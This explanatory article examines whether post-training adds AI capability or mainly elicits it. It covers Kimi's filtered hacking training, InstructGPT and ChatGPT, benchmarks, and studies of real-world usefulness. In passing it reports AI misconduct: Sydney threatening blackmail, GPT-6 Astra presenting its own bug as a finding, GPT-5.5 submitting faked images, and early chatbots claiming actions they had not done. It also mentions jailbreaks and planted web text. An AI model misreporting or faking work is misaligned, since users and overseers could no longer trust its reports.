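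Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, but a model may need to be trained on each one in many different forms. Using the facts is a further step, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that suitable fine-tuning made models better at combining new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. For the checkout bug, training on one copy of an internal note about the payment system might teach a model very little, and putting the note in the prompt would usually be easier.

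Training can also make false answers rarer without adding much knowledge. The later stages of training raised a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model's score on questions with false premises from 50.4% to 68.1%, while its score on a broad knowledge test stayed at about 91%. The model apparently became more reliable by getting better at recognising when not to answer.

### Taking the hacking data out

Researchers can also find out where a skill comes from by removing the material that seems to teach it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this in 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, and traced the improvement to security-related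 text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed security material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks for its new Kimi model, because it planned to let anyone download the model. It kept the general coding material.

The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

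About five-sixths of the improvement over K3 therefore remained after Moonshot removed the material. The filter looks more effective when measured by failures, because the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Either way, most of the new skill did not depend on that material.

Maier takes the result as evidence that hacking ability emerges from general training data. Writing exploits does draw on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, testing a guess and recovering from errors. But K3.1 Pro started from K3, whose pretraining data presumably included a good deal about computer security, and the filter could not remove what K3 had already learned. General coding practice may have made that knowledge easier to use. The filter may also have missed some relevant material.

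The size of the jump is still surprising, because on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks K3.1 Pro scored only about five points higher than K3 (61.2% versus 55.95%). Small improvements can compound when a task has many steps. In a hypothetical ten-step exploit, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole exploit about 35% of the time. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes the exploit about 82% of the time. Better reliability on familiar steps could therefore produce most of such a jump.

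Distillation may also explain Kimi K3's low score. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason why British and American government institutes found K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking. A student model would learn little about exploits from a teacher model that seldom wrote any. This explanation depends on allegations about how Moonshot trained K3. Even if the allegations are true, K3.1 Pro's rise to 81% without the security material suggests that missing examples were not K3's main weakness.

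Moonshot's comparison allowed only three attempts per task, so it can't show whether K3 gained a new capability. K3 might have solved many more tasks in 100 attempts. Filtering the later stages of training gave only partial protection against misuse, because it reduced a dangerous skill but left most of it in place.

### How much computing goes into reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning used to be a small last step. In an October 2025 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its successor, o3, used about ten times as much reinforcement learning. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Developers seldom publish exact figures, and Moonshot gives none for K3.1 Pro.

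Training on this scale is more than a light adjustment, so experiments that use a few hundred updates on a small model may be weak evidence of its effects.

Ord argues that this computing has improved models less than the headline scores suggest. Reinforcement learning improves a model's answers at a given length of reasoning and also enables it to make good use of much longer reasoning. In one comparison Ord examines, the trained model used about 30 times as many reasoning tokens as the base model, and the extra length accounted for most of the improvement. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use of the model, whereas developers pay for the training only once.

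Ord also uses OpenAI's published charts of AIME scores to compare additional reinforcement learning with longer thinking time. Letting a model think for 100 times as long raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. As a rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as a threefold increase in thinking time.

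Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile while it was inexpensive. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total cost by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, using ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over. Part of the problem is that reinforcement learning, by Ord's estimate, gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as predicting text does.

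The estimates are based on a few charts, mostly of one company's models on one kind of mathematics test. One objection is that the return depends on the training method. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU hours and found that different methods level off at different scores. A developer with a better method could therefore improve a model further than Ord's trend implies, although every method tested eventually levelled off.

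Results from 2026 show that reinforcement learning was still improving models. Microsoft AI (2026) reports "long, log-linear performance improvement" from using it to develop MAI-Thinking-1, a model that scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME without learning from other companies' models. Log-linear means that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the amount of computing by the same factor. This fits Ord's point about rising costs, but it also means that a company willing to pay for more computing can keep improving its model. Moonshot likewise reports "stable, predictable returns" from added reinforcement learning, though longer reasoning may account for some of K3.1 Pro's gains.

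Ord's distinction also does not settle whether training adds capability. A base model allowed to write 30 times as much may not benefit, since it may repeat itself or stop early. If training teaches it to check its work and try another approach, it may solve problems within 30,000 tokens that it could not solve in one attempt of that length before training. A fair comparison would let the base model use the same 30,000 tokens for 30 separate attempts. If one of those attempts usually succeeded, training would mainly have saved the user from picking out the right answer.

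### What do the AI proofs of 2026 show?

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

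These proofs show that a finished AI system can produce mathematics that nobody had written before, so models can do more than retrieve solutions from their training text. Lucky guessing, which complicates the AIME results, is implausible here because a program has checked the main results in formal versions of both proofs.

But the proofs do not show which stage of training made them possible. OpenAI has not published comparisons with its base models on the same problems, so the decisive improvement could have come from pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or a search through many attempts. A completely new construction does not prove that further training added the ability, since a base model can also combine ideas in ways nobody has tried.

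Long proofs make it harder to believe that the base model could have succeeded with a few hundred more attempts. Suppose a proof needs 500 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete it about seven times in a trillion attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete it in about 61% of attempts. Training that only made the model more reliable at each step would then let it complete a proof that it could not realistically have completed before.

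OpenAI could test this by giving a base model the same software, tools and computing power, and asking it to prove each intermediate result separately. If the base model could prove them all, the later training had mainly made the model reliable enough to connect them. If it still couldn't prove some after thousands of attempts, that would be much better evidence that training had added a new ability.

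## Why did ChatGPT succeed when benchmark scores barely moved?

ChatGPT, released by OpenAI on 30 November 2022, is the clearest case of a product becoming much more useful without much new ability in the model. It did about as well on standard tests as models already available to programmers, yet it had a mass audience within two months. Nobody has separated the causes of its success by experiment. Training on conversations, human feedback and a free chat window all made existing abilities easier to use, and the underlying models had also improved since 2020 without most people noticing.

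### Forty contractors and GPT-3

Ten months before ChatGPT, OpenAI had already made a model much more popular with its human judges, even though its scores on several public tests fell. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, its base model from 2020, to do what users asked. The result, InstructGPT, came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights.

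To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from people trying out earlier OpenAI models on a web page. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, which the researchers used for supervised fine-tuning. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

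The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

−ln σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring one. In the last stage, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.02) for moving away from the supervised version.

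Contractors then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of the full GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many weights. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining.

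The judges had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. But contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences, so the result does not depend on a few people's taste. The result also held for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself.

### How much did a good prompt recover?

GPT-3 did better when the researchers put examples of good answers before each request. InstructGPT's share of wins against GPT-3 then fell from 85% to 71%. Equally good models would each win 50%, so the examples removed 14 of the 35 percentage points of InstructGPT's lead. Two members of the team had each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team kept the one whose answers the reward model scored highest.

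Since a prompt does not change a model's weights, that part of the lead must have come from elicitation. The rest is harder to interpret because a longer search might have found a better prompt, or training might have made good answers more frequent than any prompt could. Each comparison used one answer from each model, so it could not show what GPT-3 might have produced in ten attempts.

An example in the InstructGPT paper suggests that reliability was part of the reason ChatGPT succeeded. The researchers gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. InstructGPT gave an explanation that wasn't quite correct. The paper shows GPT-3 responding with four multiple-choice options, a natural continuation if the question came from an exam. But GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time.

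For a customer, the difference between 85% and 71% also reflects the work of prompting. Anyone using GPT-3 had to find a good prompt and include it with every request. Fine-tuning moved that work to the developer, who had to do it only once.

### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made the model worse on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning that a developer gives up performance on some tasks to make a model behave as intended. They wanted to keep the tax low because a high one would give people a reason to use models without this training.

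To reduce it, they mixed in some of GPT-3's original training. Alongside each reinforcement learning update, they made another that raised the probability of ordinary text from the pretraining collection. The full objective was:

average reward − β × KL + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

They set γ to 27.8. These are the scores of the models with 175 billion weights:

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text mixed in |
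|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2), examples in prompt | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag), examples in prompt | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, examples in prompt | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), examples in prompt | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

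The mixture recovered most of the lost performance when the prompt contained examples, and contractors liked the resulting model about as much as the model trained without it. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual one did not restore the scores, probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts and so does little to preserve how the model handles other kinds of text.

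The last two rows suggest that part of the tax was not a loss of ability. With examples in the prompt, the final model scored nearly as high as GPT-3 on DROP, but without them it scored little more than half as high. The score depends on how closely an answer's words match a short reference answer, so a model that had learned to reply in full sentences could lose points even when its answer was right.

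The public tests also covered little of what customers wanted. Contractors classed about 57% of the prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering, the tasks most common in such tests. To test whether this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to each version in nearly four out of five comparisons.

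### ChatGPT's test scores

OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT and called it a "research preview". According to a report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023, draws on interviews with four people who had worked on ChatGPT. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the project, said that the models' technical abilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially", but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said that programmers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. Schulman gave no scores, but a large difference would have been surprising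 because OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from GPT-3.5, an updated GPT-3 that was also the starting point for its latest InstructGPT models.

OpenAI did publish scores for its next model, GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams. The model averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed its capability.

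Scores on some exams changed more than the average, in both directions. The score rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination and from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper, but fell from 90.9% to 84.1% on the SAT writing section. Many such exams have only a few dozen questions, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

A multiple-choice exam also leaves out much of what RLHF is for, such as explaining an answer clearly or working out what a vague question means, because the model only has to pick an option. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of collecting answers probably favoured the model that could follow instructions. That was reasonable for a test of underlying ability, but following instructions is a large part of what users need. The result also concerns the RLHF of 2022 and 2023, and is weak evidence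 about the much larger reinforcement learning runs that came later.

### How OpenAI made it

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman said the project grew out of WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser. People usually want to ask follow-up questions, so the team decided the next version should hold a conversation. They started from GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022, and eventually combined their conversation data with the data for OpenAI's instruction-following models.

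The chat format improved the training data. Earlier models had to complete a text helpfully, a task Schulman considered poorly defined for both the model and the people labelling its answers. Labellers already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave in a chat, so their judgements were easier to make and the model behaved more consistently.

Some problems took very little data to fix. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. Schulman recalled that around 30 examples of the model explaining that it could not do such things were enough to fix this, and that the correction generalized to other abilities it lacked. Like the 30 conversations that improved *LIMA*'s model, this suggests that the training drew on something the model had already learned. But the fix mattered a great deal to users, who cannot rely on an assistant that reports work it has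 not done.

### Which change made the difference?

Soon after ChatGPT launched, people disputed how much credit RLHF deserved. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared, replied in a comment that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so was probably responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. Habryka later cited a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January. The two also disagreed about how much ChatGPT had increased investment in AI.

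The underlying model had changed too, not just the use of RLHF. Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that it had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and he thought weak underlying models had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. ChatGPT's benchmark scores were close to those of its immediate predecessors, but someone who had last tried a language model in 2020 would also have noticed a large increase in ability. A better underlying model was probably necessary for ChatGPT's success, but it cannot explain why that success came in November, because programmers had been using GPT-3.5 models for months.

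The other changes are harder to separate because they arrived almost together. Commenters in the discussion, citing OpenAI's list of models, explained that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers that human reviewers rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF and came out only days before ChatGPT. Those few days were too little time to find out whether RLHF would have attracted the public without a chat window.

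Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF gave text-davinci-003 a modest advantage, and he expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The InstructGPT experiment seems to favour Habryka, since contractors preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one about 73% of the time, but that supervised model had learned only from answers that people wrote. Text-davinci-002 had learned from a model's own best answers, which already incorporate much of the human feedback.

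Schulman's account falls between the two positions. He told Patel that outsiders able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but that they would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own outputs, not just one round of training on human-written answers. He said that adding a chat window to OpenAI's existing RLHF model would also have come fairly close, although that model was worse at keeping to the facts and recognising its limits. This suggests that human feedback on the model's own answers mattered more than the algorithm, and that training on dialogue also helped. Liam Fedus, another of the developers, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect.

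Another commenter thought the excitement was mainly due to a free and convenient chat window. Someone else replied that text-davinci-002 had done poorly in several small conversation tests they had run, and that ChatGPT had seemed much better on the day it came out. This is one person's experience, but it fits the developers' view that the model itself had become better at dialogue. The chat window must still have mattered, because most people would never have used a service OpenAI designed for programmers.

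Christiano also stressed that language models had already become much better than most people realised, and ChatGPT gave millions of them a way to find out. On this view the surprise was bound to come, probably with GPT-4 at the latest. This helps to explain why people responded so quickly, but the news would not have spread if people hadn't found the product worth trying. User numbers reflect curiosity as well as usefulness, and none of these figures measure how much work ChatGPT saved anyone in its first months.

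The evidence does not support assigning each cause a percentage of ChatGPT's success. If ChatGPT needed all three of a good model, sensible behaviour in conversation and easy access, removing any one might have prevented most of that success. Leike told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that the team did not know why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

### Was Sydney a test of RLHF?

A few months later, Microsoft released a new Bing chatbot, internally named Sydney, in what looked like a natural experiment. According to an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, its output included declarations of love, encouragement to divorce and threats of blackmail. ChatGPT seldom produced such output unless users tried to trick it.

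Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed an explanation in a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*. Branwen suggested that Sydney was an early GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Branwen suspected that OpenAI had not wanted to share its valuable feedback data, as Willison notes in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*. Branwen later added that the absence of RLHF had been confirmed, but published accounts of Sydney's training conflict on this point.

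If Branwen was right, Sydney had a stronger underlying model than ChatGPT, and it also had a chat window and training on dialogue, but it had no RLHF. Habryka took Sydney's behaviour as evidence that RLHF was what had made ChatGPT a product a company could sell.

One commenter objected that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF. With more careful supervised training, Sydney might have behaved much better. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

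Web search was another difference. Sydney's prompts could include text from web pages, and some users tried to influence its answers by getting their own text into Bing's results. So many differences make Sydney weak evidence about RLHF in particular, though it is better evidence that a stronger underlying model does not guarantee a better product.

### Ordinary questions and hostile users

In the discussion with Habryka, Branwen argued more generally that two models can have similar accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary questions but behave very differently when people try to make them misbehave. A small gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on such questions may therefore be a poor guide to which one a company could safely offer to the public.

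Suppose two chatbots score the same on a benchmark of ordinary questions, but one gives a disgraceful answer to 1% of hostile prompts and the other to 0.01%. An attacker needs only one such answer, since a single screenshot may be enough to embarrass the company. The formula for pass@k therefore applies to the attacker's attempts. After 300 hostile prompts, the chance of at least one disgraceful answer is about 95% for the first chatbot and 3% for the second.

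Fine-tuning made InstructGPT better than GPT-3 at following instructions, including instructions to write offensive text. Ouyang and colleagues used software to rate the toxicity of both models' text from 0 to 1. With no special instruction, the models scored almost the same (0.231 for GPT-3 and 0.234 for InstructGPT). When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT was less toxic (0.196, against 0.233 for GPT-3). When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic (0.400, against 0.285 for GPT-3).

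ChatGPT had further training in refusing such requests, but Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that it was still quite easy to write prompts that got round the refusals. After the launch, OpenAI collected successful attacks from users and had one chatbot try to provoke another into bad answers, then added the results to its training data. Making a chatbot better at resisting these attacks would hardly change its exam scores, but a company would need to do so before releasing it to millions of people.

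## How well do benchmark scores predict usefulness at work?

Benchmark scores are a fairly good guide to which AI models are better, but a poor guide to how much work a model can take over. ChatGPT became much more useful while its test scores hardly changed, and scores can also rise faster than usefulness. In late 2026, the models with the best scores still failed most of the realistic projects that researchers gave them, though they completed far more than the models of a year earlier. Scores can overstate usefulness partly because benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work and automatic marking accepts some things a client would reject. Small errors also add up over a long job, and someone has to check the result.

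### Tasks that are easy to mark

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says it mainly tests the ability to fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects. Models may have seen the projects, and even the fixes, during pretraining. But the shop's code is private, and the checkout bug may involve a payment system that no public document describes. A model that scores 80% on the benchmark won't necessarily fix 80% of the shop's bugs.

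Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, because they can then score thousands of attempts at little cost. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this preference helps to explain why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores. They add that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, as schools drill students for an exam.

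Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements based on what Epoch expects of its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

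The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which could easily have misled someone who read only the conclusion.

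A model that meets 65% of the requirements may complete far fewer than 65% of the tasks. If a task had ten requirements, and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time. In November, Epoch tested newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The test used a few tasks from one research organisation, so the result may not apply to other office work.

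### Passing the tests and passing review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

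METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI patches must reflect differences of taste. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. Even then, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

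Some of the rejected patches were just untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported bug, so the tests had missed real faults. For the checkout bug, a patch might give the right total for the two discount codes in the tests but the wrong total for a third.

Automatic marking can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and that such tests may reject a different but valid solution. METR found little sign of this. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found an acceptable patch for only one task.

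The study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since then.

Other benchmarks have faults too. In October 2026, Epoch published reviews of eight benchmarks, verifying one and judging three flawed. The other four had too little public information for a verdict, as Mantell and Stewart report.

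### Long jobs and small errors

Small gains in reliability compound over a long job, as in the ten-step exploit. The table shows how often a whole job succeeds if the steps are independent and a mistake in any of them spoils the result:

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Scores of 95% and 99% look similar on a benchmark of single steps. Whether the difference matters to a user depends on how long the result takes to check. As with the checkout bug, the user always has to check the result and sometimes has to redo the job by hand. If checking takes 40% as long as doing the job by hand, the model saves time only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time.

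For a 20-step job that takes ten hours by hand and four hours to check, using a model with 95% reliability per step takes 10.4 hours on average, slightly longer than working without one. At 99% the average falls to 5.8 hours, and at 99.9% to 4.2 hours. Fine-tuning that raised reliability from 95% to 99% per step would therefore make the model save the user about two-fifths of the ten hours, even if it could already do every step before fine-tuning.

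Real errors don't compound quite like this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimates of how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. These are the figures, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports them:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
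| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October success rate fell from 46% to 35% when task length doubled. If errors were independent and any one of them ruined the task, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving about 21%. The drop may have been smaller because agents can notice and repair some mistakes. The tasks also differ, and length makes little difference if an agent always succeeds at some kinds of work and always fails at others.

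The kind of work mattered more than its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A team in either area would learn very little from a single average for "research tasks".

The rise since March is also hard to interpret because the researchers were giving the agents a different mix of tasks by October. The agents had probably improved, but the researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them. Both count as progress in usefulness for OpenAI, but only the first is evidence about the model.

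### The cost of checking

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 measured usefulness more directly than any benchmark can. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when they could (uncertainty range 2% to 39%), even though the best models of the time could solve about half of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

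The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and spent time reading and correcting what it wrote. People who know a project well can fix a bug quickly by hand, so AI saves them time only if its output is very quick to check. The same tools might have helped a newcomer to the project much more.

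METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part in the first one now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included zero. The estimates probably understated the time saved, because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and either stayed out of the study or held back the tasks for which they most wanted its help. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, and set out to redesign the experiment.

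Their reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it is useful. But the first trial showed that programmers can be wrong about whether a tool saves time, and they may also prefer AI because it makes the work less tiring.

Checking AI output can be a burden even for experts using the newest models. OpenAI's researchers complained to interviewers about "AI slop" and poor research judgement, according to The Rundown AI, although the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. In October 2026, the company also withdrew three AI-generated mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. It revised fourteen others.

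### The Remote Labor Index

Another approach is to give an AI agent a whole job and ask whether a client would pay for the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 freelance projects, collected mostly from workers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video game development and data analysis. A typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the averages were 29 hours and $633.

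Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the result a professional delivered. An agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then independently compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, with the majority deciding. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work is acceptable and satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's.

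Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that work could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked reviewers for an overall judgement instead. The reviewers agreed 94% of the time, though agreement is easy when almost all the work fails. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

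In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and the projects it completed were worth only about 1.2% of the total value. Many of the agents' failures were basic. For example, one agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had problems such as corrupt, empty or unusable files, 36% were incomplete, and 46% were of poor quality (some had more than one problem).

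The best score rose quickly after that:

| Published | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Better models cannot explain all of the earlier rise. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the July tests used improved software, in which a second agent played a demanding client. This agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back for correction. These checks probably caught many of the empty files and missing parts common in 2025.

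Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. The $150 limit is close to the $200 that a typical project had cost when a person did it. Mazeika and colleagues account for the cost of using AI with a separate measure, "autoflation", which is how much the total cost of all the projects falls when each is completed in the cheapest acceptable way, by a person or an AI.

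In the July tests, the researchers also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI. The AI reviewers, calibrated on older models, ranked the newer models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model itself.

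The 41.3% automation rate applies only to the kinds of projects in the index, which leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It therefore doesn't show that a company could hand over 41.3% of its freelance work. Someone also has to check which results are acceptable. In the original study, reviewers needed only about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare each result with a finished professional version, which a real client would not have.

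In other ways the index understates usefulness. It counts a nearly finished website as a failure, though a professional might finish it in an hour. It also gives the agent no chance to revise its work after hearing from the client, which human freelancers routinely do.

The results also suggest that errors building up over a long job don't fully explain which tasks are hard for AI. According to 新智元, tasks that take people longer were not generally harder for AI across the index, although they are in some fields, such as programming. A long video project may be easier for an agent than a short piece of design work that it has to inspect by eye.

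### A score belongs to a system

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified the result. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so it shows what the model can do with suitable software around it. On the standard setup, which other models also use, it scored 70.3%.

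The choice of setup affects which model appears to be ahead. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That was higher than Astra's score on the standard setup but lower than its score on the adapted one. A company that plans to use Astra with its own software can't assume that either score applies.

Because scores can differ by 30 points with no change in the model, the effect of fine-tuning is also hard to measure. If developers improve the scaffold at the same time as they train the model, anyone comparing the old product with the new one will attribute the gains from both to the training. For a fair comparison, both versions of the model need the same tools, instructions and budget, and ideally each should also have a scaffold adapted to it.

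Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index with two scaffolds. It completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. That is only about four projects versus two, so the difference could be chance, but operating a computer through the screen clearly gave the model no large advantage.

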